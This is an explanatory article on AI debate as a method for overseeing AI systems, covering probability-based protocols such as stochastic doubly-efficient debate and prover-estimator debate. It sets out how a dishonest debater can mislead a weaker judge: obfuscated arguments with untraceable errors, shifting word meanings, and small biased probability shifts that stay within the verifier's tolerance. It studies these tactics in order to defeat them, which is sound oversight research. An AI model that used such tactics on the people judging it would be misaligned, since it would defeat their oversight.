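# AI debate protocols in which debaters argue over probability estimates

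## Why would debaters argue over probabilities instead of verdicts?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. The judge names a winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that debaters will learn to give correct answers because correct answers are easier to defend. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and in most designs since then each debater defends a verdict that a claim is true or false. In a smaller family of designs, one debater states how probable each claim is, and the other looks for a probability that is wrong. These designs respond to a weakness of debate over verdicts, which is that a dishonest debater can build an argument whose error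 nobody can find.

### Answers that cost too much to check

People usually train an AI system either by showing it what to do or by rating what it has done. Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by whether a person can demonstrate them, only judge the results, or do neither. A person can demonstrate how to pick up a block. Few people could steer an oddly jointed robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it succeeded. On harder tasks a person can do neither, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but someone would then have to check whether it is real, and the reply to this criticism may also be flawed.

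Often checking is possible in principle but takes too much work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, consider an AI system that writes large pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of software. An expert could read a single request line by line, but hardly all the ones that training would need. A blog post on AI-found attacks in cryptography, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), gives two examples that differ sharply in how much work checking takes. For a full attack on a weakened version of the HAWK signature scheme, anyone can run the code for a few hours and see whether it recovers keys. For a subtle speed-up of an attack on the AES cipher, even with a computer-checked proof, human experts must confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

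### How debate narrows a large claim

In the 2018 game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as empirical.

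"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and leans back when Bob mentions that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, the debaters follow one line of argument until they reach a statement that the judge can assess and the loser cannot answer. If both play well, that line is evidence about all the arguments they did not make. In a first test with machines, debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels shown, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The test was an easy one because the debaters could not misreport a pixel and had no long argument to take apart.

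Recursive debate narrows the dispute systematically. One debater, the prover, supports its claim with a *decomposition*, which is a set of smaller claims (subclaims) and a rule for combining their answers into an answer to the larger claim. The opponent disputes one subclaim, the prover decomposes that one in turn, and they repeat this until the disputed subclaim is small enough for the judge to evaluate. The number of subclaims per claim is the width, q, and the number of levels is the depth, d. The complete tree can have q<sup>d</sup> claims at the bottom, but a debate follows only one path through it.

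Counting primes shows how much work this saves the judge. Suppose the prover states how many primes there are among the first 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) numbers, and how many there are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. After twenty halvings, the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test that number for primality, instead of testing about a million. The software example works similarly, but in ordinary language. The reviewing debater claims that a function returns a wrong value on some input, and the programming debater traces the function step by step. The reviewer then disputes one library call in that trace. The dispute comes down to which version of the library runs in production, and a person can look that up without understanding the pull request.

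Irving and colleagues proved that debates of this kind can settle every question in the complexity class PSPACE if both sides play as well as possible. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The judge needs only enough computing power to check small claims.

A debate protocol should guarantee that an honest debater can win when defending a correct answer (*completeness*) and can stop an opponent who defends a wrong one (*soundness*). Both guarantees depend on how much computation the honest debater has. The 2018 proof sets no limit on that computation, but real AI systems have limits. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) therefore includes a time limit in its definition of a protocol. When the answer is correct, the first player must have a strategy that runs within the limit and persuades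 the judge with at least a certain probability against every opponent.

### An error that nobody can find

Soundness can fail when computation is limited. Suppose x is the product of two large primes and the question is whether x is prime. Both debaters can quickly find that it is not, because the Miller–Rabin test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this gap between knowing that x has factors and knowing what they are to show how a prover can defend the false answer.

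The prover claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into q intervals and asserts, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. The decomposition is valid, since x would be prime if all q subclaims were true. The opponent has run a primality test and knows that at least one subclaim is false, but the rules require it to say which one.

Suppose the intervals cover only the numbers up to the square root of x, where exactly one of the two primes lies, and the prover draws the boundaries so that, as far as either debater can tell, every interval is equally likely to contain that prime. With ten intervals, the opponent has a one in ten chance of picking the false subclaim. The prover then divides the chosen interval into ten more, and the opponent picks again. After six rounds, the chance that the opponent has picked the false subclaim every time is one in a million.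 Otherwise, the debate ends in an interval with no factors, where everything the prover asserts is true. The judge checks the last subclaim, finds it correct, and awards the debate to the prover, whose original answer was wrong.

An opponent that could reliably choose the right interval could factor x quickly. As of December 2026, that is still considered infeasible for numbers the size of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit challenge number. According to a Financial Times report relayed in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic recently found in some cryptography did not break encryption at that size. Even the far smaller RSA-896 took about 30 GPU-years to factor in September, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

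Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, an argument known to contain an error that neither debater can feasibly locate. Letting the opponent win by merely asserting that there is an error somewhere would not fix the rules, as Barnes and Christiano show in *Debate update* (December 2020) by reversing the example. In their version, an honest prover says that x is composite and supports this with a proof that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the primality test never errs when it calls a number composite. A dishonest opponent can reply that one of these steps must be wrong, though it cannot tell which. The judge is in nearly the same position as before, with a complicated argument that one debater vouches for and the other says fails at some unknown point. If the rules favour the debater who vouches for the argument, obfuscated arguments win and the protocol is not sound,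 but if they favour the one who doubts it, long correct arguments lose and the protocol is not complete.

Barnes and Christiano do not believe that the primality example would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is easy while factoring is hard, so failing to find an error is strong evidence when checking the proof but very weak evidence when factoring. They also accept that debaters could write out their entire arguments for inspection. That works when the argument is short enough to write down, but it gives up much of what made debate attractive. In complexity terms, debate could then settle questions in MA rather than PSPACE. MA is roughly the class of questions whose answers come with a complete proof that an efficient checker, allowed to make random choices, can verify.

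### The human experiments

Obfuscation became a serious objection to debate because people produced it in plain language while arguing about physics. It would matter less in practice if it required number theory.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debate experiments that began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Human experts stood in for capable AI systems. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. A judge without their expertise had to pick the right answer, and the researchers wanted judges to succeed more than 90 percent of the time with at most ten minutes to read and decide. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside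 it melts.

In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the conversation away from their weak points. These debates did not work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team moved to a recursive format. In each round, a debater backed its position with two to four claims, within 250 characters, and the other side could object. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and the final round decided the whole debate.

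Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air, depending on which step was under attack. The researchers responded with *cross-examination*, which means questioning a separate copy of a debater that has not seen the rest of the debate and so cannot fit its definitions to what came later. Nobody can copy a human, so they proposed that a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds should answer instead.

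Cross-examination pins down what a debater means, but it does not help an honest debater who understands every step of an argument and still cannot tell which one is wrong. Barnes had this problem while playing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes reasoned that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But a plausible argument from the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, implied that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong somewhere but could not find the mistake.

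By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had a general recipe for defending an assigned answer. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong, and that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the process.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a proposition with an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater asserts two things:

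1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, but nobody in the debate knows which. To defend the first, the debater introduces B, another proposition with an even chance of being true, and claims that B implies A and that "B implies A" itself implies A. The debater splits the second claim in the same way, using a proposition C. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further level doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and any claim the judge examines has about a 99.9 percent chance of being true.

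As far as they could tell, Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The results did not look different from honest arguments, which were also long and also collapsed if one step failed. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically. The experiments therefore show that someone who knows a question well can build such an argument, but not how often it would defeat a fresh expert.

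### What a debater still knows

Debates already involved probabilities because debaters often had good reason to be unsure of a subclaim. A rule that simply rewarded the better-looking answer punished them for admitting it. If a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, the honest debater says 98 percent and the dishonest one says 99.99. If the win goes to whoever gave the true outcome the higher probability, the exaggerator wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore adopted a proper scoring rule, which awards points so that a debater expects to do best by stating what it actually believes. With a logarithmic score, for example, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 points relative to the honest debater each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false, so it ends up clearly behind over a hundred such claims.

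Arguing over probabilities did not solve the problem of obfuscation. Both honest and obfuscated arguments end in claims that one debater calls certain and the other calls almost certain, and the judge has to tell the two apart. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest arguments as trees. They filled in less than half of each tree, around 30 claims, and the largest disagreement over any claim at the bottom was roughly 100 percent versus 96 percent. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

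Even so, probabilities let a debater express information that verdicts leave out. If the honest debater calls any one of the 1,024 claims false, it is almost certainly wrong, and if it calls them all true, it has conceded the debate. But it can accurately say that each claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false and that one of them is certainly false. In the primality example, it can say that each of the q intervals contains the factor with probability 1/q.

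Debaters have to state that one claim is certain to fail, as well as giving each claim its own probability. If the 1,024 claims were independent, the probability that all of them hold would be about 37 percent, but here it is zero. Barnes and Christiano found the same problem with two claims, A and B, that could not both be true. A debater who gave each claim 50 percent left out this incompatibility, which made the argument fail. Under their rules, the debater would give A 50 percent, and then give B zero percent on the assumption that A is true.

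A debater that states probabilities can be *calibrated*, meaning that the claims it gives probability p turn out true about a fraction p of the time. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast, even if the forecaster can't tell which of those days will stay dry. Similarly, an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can say how likely each part is to be wrong, even though it cannot find the error.

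A debater could also abuse this freedom by calling every step of a sound argument doubtful, so the other side needs a way to challenge a bad estimate. Three designs provide one. In market making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in June 2020, one AI system predicts what probability the judge will settle on after hearing the arguments, and another supplies arguments meant to move that prediction. In the stochastic version of doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, one debater writes out a full argument with a probability for each uncertain step, and the other may challenge a step whose probability is wrong. In prover-estimator debate, from 2025, the prover breaks the question into subclaims, and an opponent called the estimator assigns them probabilities. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun corrected the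 main theorem of the prover-estimator paper for its July 2026 version.

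## How does debate work when each step of the argument is uncertain?

The stochastic version of doubly-efficient debate resembles debate over verdicts, except that the debaters dispute the probability of a step instead of its truth. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set out the design in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, posted in November 2023 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024.

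"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only polynomial time and that judging the debate takes far less work than that. Polynomial time means that the debater's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The protocol must let the honest debater win even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation.

### A plan with judgement calls in it

Suppose a researcher plans a review of the evidence on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan is to search the literature, drop every study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. An AI system could do much of this mechanically, but whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of human judgement.

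In the theory, the plan is a program M, the literature is its input x, and the program runs for T steps. At each step it writes a 0 or a 1, either by applying a fixed rule to earlier bits or by recording the judge's answer to a yes-or-no question. These bits form the transcript, and the last one is the answer. Without debate, someone who did not trust the AI system would need people to answer every question, up to T of them.

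If the judge always gave the same answer to the same question, debate would cut this to a single question. Alice, who defends the answer, writes out the whole transcript. If her last bit is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest Bob can find such a step by running the program once himself. He points to it, and a *verifier*, a short procedure that applies the rules and can consult the judge, checks it against the few earlier bits it depends on, without reading the rest of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows more generally that, for any problem that a debate of polynomial length can settle, the verifier needs only about log n queries, where n is the size of the problem.

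But human judges do not always agree. Some raters would call a particular study flawed and others would not. The stochastic version therefore treats the judge's answer as a random draw, as if a randomly chosen rater answered each time. Bob can no longer object that a bit is wrong, since either bit could have come up. But the probability of a "yes" has a correct value, so Alice must state it and Bob can dispute it.

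The program's output now also varies from run to run. The theory covers questions where the program outputs 1 either more than two-thirds of the time, which counts as a yes, or less than one-third of the time, which counts as a no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no.

### One round of the debate

The debaters go through the program's T steps in order. Each round has four parts:

1. Alice states a probability p̂ that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
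2. Alice and Bob jointly produce a random number z between 0 and 1.
3. The next bit is 1 if z is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob either lets the step stand or aborts the debate.

To produce z, each debater picks a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. If Alice picks 0.3 and Bob picks 0.9, the sum is 1.2 and z is 0.2. If p̂ is 0.75, the next bit is 1. As long as the two numbers are chosen independently, z is uniformly random if either debater picks uniformly at random, so one honest debater is enough to make the draw fair.

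This would fail if one debater saw the other's number first, because it could then choose its own number to produce any z. To prevent this, each debater gets its opponent's number by cross-examining a copy of the opponent that has not seen the debater's own number. With language models, this only requires removing the earlier messages from the model's context.

The random draw keeps the argument short by selecting one path. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so a transcript that followed both possible answers to every uncertain question could double in length at each one. Alice cannot choose the path, since each bit is 1 with probability exactly p̂. She can bias the outcome only by stating a false probability, which Bob can challenge.

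If Bob aborts, the verifier asks the judge the disputed question many times and measures how often the answer is "yes". Bob wins if this frequency differs from p̂ by more than a small tolerance; otherwise Alice wins. If the step only applied a fixed rule, the verifier carries it out instead. If Bob never aborts, the last bit decides the debate and the verifier doesn't consult the judge.

Bob sees the bit before deciding whether to abort, so a dishonest Bob could wait for an unlucky draw. This would gain it little, because the verifier checks the stated probability, not the bit, and an honest Alice's probability passes the check at least 98 percent of the time.

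In the caffeine review, suppose Alice leaves out a study and says that a human would find a clear methodological flaw in it with probability 3/4. Bob aborts, and the study goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share of raters who find the flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

Alice can lose this dispute even if most raters agree that the study is flawed. Suppose 95 percent of them see the flaw. Alice was right that people would tend to reject the study, which would have been enough to win a debate over verdicts. But at her stated probability of 3/4, the study stays in the analysis in 25 percent of runs, when it should stay in only 5 percent. If the study favours her conclusion, she can cheat by understating the probability. The disputed number is a forecast of what raters would say, not the chance that the study is flawed.

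*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* assumes that the debaters can predict human answers from what they learned in training, so they do not question real people during a debate. Only the verifier's questions go to human raters, so only those questions count towards the amount of human judgement required. After training, the same debate runs without any human answers, and users trust Alice's output as long as Bob does not abort.

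### Why small errors matter

The verifier cannot measure a probability exactly, so it has to tolerate small discrepancies. Alice could exploit this by shifting every probability slightly in the same direction. Over T steps, shifts of about 1/T each can change the final answer.

How much damage small errors in the probabilities do depends on the program. Suppose a program asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question and outputs the answer of one of them, chosen at random. If Alice shifts every probability by 0.1 percentage points, the probability that the program outputs "yes" also shifts by 0.1 points. Now suppose the program outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, and everyone is certain to say yes. If Alice gives each person a 99.9 percent chance of saying yes, the program outputs the wrong answer about 43 percent of the time.

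Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use a number K to measure this sensitivity. Let O be the judge and O′ any other judge, which may answer the same questions with different probabilities. The program M is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every O′,

max<sub>x</sub> |P[M<sup>O</sup>(x) = 1] − P[M<sup>O′</sup>(x) = 1]| < K · max<sub>z</sub> |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

where x ranges over the inputs, z now ranges over the questions a program can put to the judge, and M<sup>O</sup> means the program running with judge O. (Strictly, each maximum is a supremum, the smallest number that no value exceeds.) In words, replacing the judge changes the probability of the final answer by less than K times the largest change in the probability of any single response. K is about 1 for the program that repeats one random person's answer, and more than 400 for the one that checks for an odd or even count. No program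 with T steps needs a K larger than the order of T.

A majority vote can fall anywhere between these cases. If each rater has a 60 percent chance of saying yes and the vote is large, the result holds until the probabilities shift by about ten points, so K is at most about 10 however many people vote. If the vote is almost evenly split, K grows with the square root of the number of voters. Even with a sensible procedure, K is low only if small changes in the probabilities would not change the answer.

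### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.2 in the paper applies to any question that a K-Lipschitz program can decide in T steps. If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever strategy Bob uses. If the right answer is no, Alice beats an honest Bob with probability at most 2/5, whatever strategy she uses.

The honest debater does work of order K²T log T, which for a fixed K is only slightly more than running the program once. The verifier asks the judge on the order of K² questions, and its total work is of order K² + l log T, where l is the length of a question. Since running the program with a human judge could take T questions, the protocol saves human effort when K is well below √T. The most favourable case is when K stays constant as the program gets longer. The conference slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* give an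 informal version of the theorem, in which any problem that a probabilistic algorithm can solve needs only a constant number of human judgements. This version omits K, and it does not hold unless K is bounded.

The honest side wins with probability 3/5, which is a narrow lead. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result increases that probability, but reaching 99 percent takes around 130 repetitions. A 60 percent chance of winning on each question is enough for training, which only requires honest play to earn more on average than dishonest play.

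The proof must show that a dishonest Alice cannot move the result far by telling small lies. Let D be 150K, rounded up. An honest Bob estimates each probability by sampling its own predictions of the judge, and aborts if Alice's number differs from its estimate by 1/(2D) or more. The verifier has a tolerance of 1/(4D). When K is 1, D is 150, so Bob aborts at a gap of about 0.33 percentage points and the verifier's tolerance is about 0.17 points.

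Suppose the right answer to a question is no and K is 1. If Alice misstates a probability by half a point or more, Bob almost certainly aborts, and the verifier then sides with Bob at least 98 percent of the time. If the error is between a quarter and half a point, Bob may or may not notice it. Bob still wins at least 98 percent of the time if it aborts, but otherwise the false number stands. Errors below a quarter of a point nearly always stand. Alice can therefore get away with errors of up to about half a point at every step.

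The K-Lipschitz condition keeps these errors from building up. Suppose Alice says 75.4 percent where the truth is 75. The debaters then draw the bit exactly as if they had asked a judge who says yes 75.4 percent of the time. The same is true at every step, so a full run with small errors is equivalent to an honest run with one alternative judge, whose probabilities all lie within 1/D of the real ones. The condition limits how much replacing the judge this way can change the final probability, so all T errors together move it by less than K/D, which is at most 1/150.

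The figure of 2/5 is the sum of four terms:

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5

Here 1/3 is the maximum probability that the program outputs 1 when the right answer is no, and 1/150 is the drift that Alice can cause. The proof allows another 1/25 for the chance that Alice gets away with a large lie, mostly because the verifier draws an unlucky sample. The last 1/50 covers Bob's own sampling errors, which contribute less than 1/(50T) in each of the T rounds.

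When the right answer is yes, the program outputs 1 at least two-thirds of the time. The proof subtracts the same 1/150 from this probability, this time for errors in Alice's honest estimates. It then multiplies by 49/50 twice, once for the risk that one of those estimates is badly off and once for the risk of an unlucky sample after an abort. This gives about 0.634, which is above 3/5.

### How many judgements is a constant number?

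The guarantee requires a lot of human labour in practice. After an abort, the verifier asks the judge the same question 192D² ln 100 times, which is about 20 million times for K = 1 and about 2 billion for K = 10. Complexity theory treats these numbers as constant because they do not depend on the length of the argument. But if the argument has fewer than 20 million steps, asking people about every step would take less labour.

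A designer could use smaller constants. If the protocol allowed a drift of 1/10 instead of 1/150, the verifier would need about 88,000 answers for K = 1. By the same calculation as in the proof, honest debaters would still win about 54 percent of the time as Alice and 51 percent as Bob. But with such small margins, the debate would need many more repetitions to give a reliable answer.

The number of samples the verifier needs grows with K², even with better constants. If K doubles, the verifier has to measure the probability twice as precisely, which takes four times as many samples. Reliably telling 60 percent from 70 percent takes a few hundred judgements, and the gaps that matter here are less than one percentage point. In the caffeine example, for K = 1, Alice would win only if the share of raters who see a flaw fell between about 74.8 and 75.2 percent. With 20 raters, chance would typically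 move that share by about ten points.

The debaters must also be very accurate. In the proof, an honest Alice has to predict the judge's probabilities to within 1/(8D), which is less than a tenth of a percentage point when K is 1. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that this may assume too much of real AI systems, and leave open whether debaters could succeed with only roughly accurate predictions.

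They also leave open what happens when the judge is biased. The protocol can handle raters who disagree, but it measures only how often they say yes. If most raters mistake an unusual but sound method for a flaw, an honest Alice must give a high probability that they would call the study flawed, and the program will probably drop a good study.

### The computer-checked proof

The authors also wrote a version of Theorem 6.2 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Irving (2023) announced it in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, posted on the Lean community's chat forum the day the paper came out, and called the paper "just a baby step" towards later results. According to the paper, the constants in the Lean version differ from those in the text, and readers who are unsure should trust the Lean ones.

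The paper and the Lean theorem give the honest debater the same guarantee, but they define soundness differently. The paper has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, while the Lean theorem has 3/5 for both. Irving explained in reply to a reader that both Lean figures are probabilities of success, which only have to exceed 1/2. The paper's 2/5 is the greatest chance that a dishonest Alice wins, so an honest Bob wins with probability at least 1 − 2/5 = 3/5, which is the Lean figure for soundness.

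Other differences limit what the computer has checked. In the Lean code that Irving posted, the random draw is a fixed part of the protocol, and Bob accepts or rejects Alice's probability before the draw. The proof therefore does not cover how two debaters who distrust each other produce a random number. According to the project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the code also counts only questions to the judge as running time and does not account for memory.

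The Lean theorem is slightly stronger in one respect, because it defines K for one input at a time. The paper's definition covers all inputs at once, so a single finely balanced question can raise K for the whole class. Under the Lean definition, a review with a clear conclusion can have a low K even if the same plan applied to another literature would end in a near tie.

### The argument has to be written out

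In another version of the protocol, the researcher doesn't have to supply the plan. Alice receives only the question about caffeine and writes both a plan and a step-by-step justification for it. The program M queries the judge on whether each step of the justification is clearly correct, and carries out the plan. The guarantee and the resources required are the same as before. This version covers the questions in MA, with human judgement added. Barnes and Christiano said debate could still settle this class of questions if debaters wrote out their entire arguments.

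Obfuscated arguments do not work under these rules because every step of the transcript is small enough for the judge to assess and for an honest Bob to predict. Bob can find any significant error by going through the steps one at a time. In the primality example, a judge could not confirm in one step that a huge interval contains no factor of x, so Alice would have to show the division for every number in the interval. For a 2,048-bit product of two primes of similar size, the intervals together contain about 2<sup>1024</sup> numbers, which would make the transcript too long for any debate.

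Long but honest arguments run into the same limit. The protocol reduces how much of the argument people have to check, but Alice still has to produce all of it and Bob has to go through it. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen (2024) considers the objection that some of an AI system's reasoning might have no human-checkable form. Brown-Cohen replies that human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, and that by a standard assumption in computer science, one kind of computation can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. A human-checkable form should therefore exist, but it may be far too long to write, for instance if the AI system has learned a shortcut from its training data and the only way to justify the shortcut is to go back through the data.

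The LessWrong user "lunatic at large" gives an engineering example. Someone has the blueprint of a submarine and wants to know whether it will be watertight at a depth of one kilometre. A trusted physics simulation with a resolution of one nanometre could settle the question, but it would take ten thousand years, so neither debater can run it.

A recursive debate would avoid writing out the whole argument. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that only AI systems can assess, and justifying each one would take 1,000 steps that humans can check. The full transcript would have a million steps. Instead, Alice would write the 1,000 large steps, Bob would dispute one, and Alice would expand only that one, so she would write 2,000 steps in total.

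However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that this shortcut brings back obfuscated arguments. If one of the 1,000 large steps is false and neither debater knows which, Bob has to expand them all to find it, which takes a million steps, as many as without recursion.

Brown-Cohen's post explores a fix in which Bob may challenge Alice to solve similar problems whose answers Bob has planted. In the primality example, Bob could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask Alice which interval contains one of them. If Alice could not answer, the judge would learn that anyone's failure to find a factor in such an interval is little evidence that the interval contains none. Brown-Cohen found that this approach works in some cases and fails in others. The following year, Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried a different approach, prover-estimator debate, which keeps the recursion.

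## What are the rules of prover-estimator debate?

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and never has to name a false one. The prover has to find a wrong estimate.

### Reviewing code without finding the bug

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the AI system that writes large pull requests. Spotting bugs by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests showing that those parts work. The estimator acts as this reviewer. It may doubt that any one test is good evidence and still think the code probably works, because several tests support that conclusion. A prover with sound code therefore has to supply enough reliable tests.

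A prover with bad code may not know where the bugs are. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but both a reviewer and whoever wrote it would struggle to say where. If the reviewer had to name a faulty line to reject the code, it might well be approved. An estimator can instead assign low probabilities to the prover's claims that each part of the function works. The prover then has to say which of these probabilities is unreasonable, and it knows no more about that than the estimator does.

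In prover-estimator debate, the prover has to justify only the parts of this code that the debate reaches, whereas doubly-efficient debate would require it to document every part.

### From the question down to the judge

In the corrected paper of July 2026, a debate over an argument with d levels of decomposition begins with an opening, runs from round d down to round 1, and ends with the judge in round 0. The payoffs depend on ρ, which limits how much an error can grow from one level to the next. If the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the larger claim is off by at most ρ times ε. The designer chooses ρ, a number above 1, before the debate and sets r = 1/ρ.

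The opening has three steps:

1. The prover answers the question with yes or no.
2. The estimator states the probability p<sub>d</sub> that the right answer is yes.
3. A trusted source of randomness draws "yes" with probability p<sub>d</sub> and "no" otherwise. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover receives r<sup>d+1</sup>.

Each round k, from d down to 1, starts with a claim that the estimator has already given a probability, p<sub>k</sub>. In round d, this claim is the original question.

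4. The prover calls p<sub>k</sub> too low, about right or too high. The call c is 1, 0 or −1 respectively.
5. The prover breaks the claim into q subclaims.
6. The estimator states a joint distribution over the q answers, which means a probability for every possible combination of true and false.
7. The random source draws one combination from this distribution. The decomposition's rule for combining answers turns it into an answer m for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover receives r<sup>k</sup> · c · (m − p<sub>k</sub>).
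8. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue. The probability that the estimator's distribution gives to this subclaim becomes p<sub>k−1</sub>, and the next round begins.

In round 0 the claim is small enough for the judge:

9. The prover makes a last call on p<sub>0</sub>, and the judge rules that the claim is true (1) or false (0). The prover receives c times the difference between the ruling and p<sub>0</sub>.

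The game is zero-sum, so the estimator loses whatever the prover receives, and gains when the prover's reward is negative. The prover's total is the opening reward plus the rewards from every round. (The paper's statement of the rules leaves the opening reward out of the final sum, but its proofs count it.)

The June 2025 forum summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving describes an earlier form of the protocol, so its formulas do not fit the rules above. In that version, the round number counts up to d, and r is greater than 2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability conditional on the earlier subclaims, and the judge checks in every round whether the estimates are consistent.

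Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting a language model's estimates by sampling its answer to the same question many times, or by reading off the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

### What the payments are for

The opening reward gives the prover a reason to answer correctly. If the estimator knows every answer and reports it truthfully, the prover has nothing to correct and earns nothing in the later rounds, so without the opening reward it would do as well with a wrong answer as with a right one. The opening reward is larger, on average, when the estimator assigns a higher probability to the prover's answer.

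The reward in step 7 checks whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. Without it, an estimator could call a true claim at the top improbable, tell the truth about everything below, and never lose a ruling, because the judge rules on only one small claim at the bottom. Step 7 penalizes this inconsistency. If the estimator gave the larger claim 60 percent and its new distribution makes that claim certain, a prover that called 60 percent too low is rewarded for the gap of 0.4. The random draw and the combining rule determine mechanically whether the two statements fit together, so nobody has to judge that.

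The prover gains only if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If it is wrong, it loses the amount that the opposite call would have gained. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, neither debater knows which, and the estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one, says 90 percent is too low and goes to the judge, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. It can also decline the bet by saying the estimate is about right.

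The prover must choose a direction before it sees the estimator's new distribution. An honest estimator may change its mind about a claim when it sees the decomposition, because the subclaims can contain new information. If the prover could wait for the new numbers, it would always choose the right direction and gain from every honest revision. Because it must choose first, it gains only from revisions that it can predict.

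### Why the estimator states a joint distribution

Separate probabilities for the subclaims do not determine the probability of the larger claim. Suppose a claim is true if at least two of its three subclaims are, and each subclaim has probability 0.733. The claim has probability 0.82 if the subclaims are independent, but 0.6 if either all three are true or exactly two are false. The consistency check needs a single probability for the claim, so the estimator has to specify how the subclaims depend on each other. A joint distribution does this, and contains the same information as the conditional answers that Barnes and Christiano used.

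The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each extra subclaim, from 8 for three subclaims to 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the width q to stay constant as the questions get larger. A prover with a hundred pieces of evidence would have to arrange them over several levels.

### The judge's part

The judge rules once per debate, on the last claim. Before the ruling, there is a form of cross-examination in which a copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate supplies the details the claim refers to. In the software example, this keeps the prover from choosing a library version to suit the function under discussion.

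The judge gives one fixed answer to each question, unlike the judge in the stochastic version of doubly-efficient debate. A probability of 75 percent therefore expresses the estimator's uncertainty about that answer, not a prediction of how raters would split, and a single ruling from the judge settles the last bet.

This also means that the estimator's other probabilities are never checked directly against the truth. The judge's ruling tests one estimate per debate, and the earlier ones are tested only against the estimator's own later statements. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained a version of the protocol that instead scored the estimator on the squared difference between its probabilities and a stronger model's verdicts.

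### The prover chooses the target

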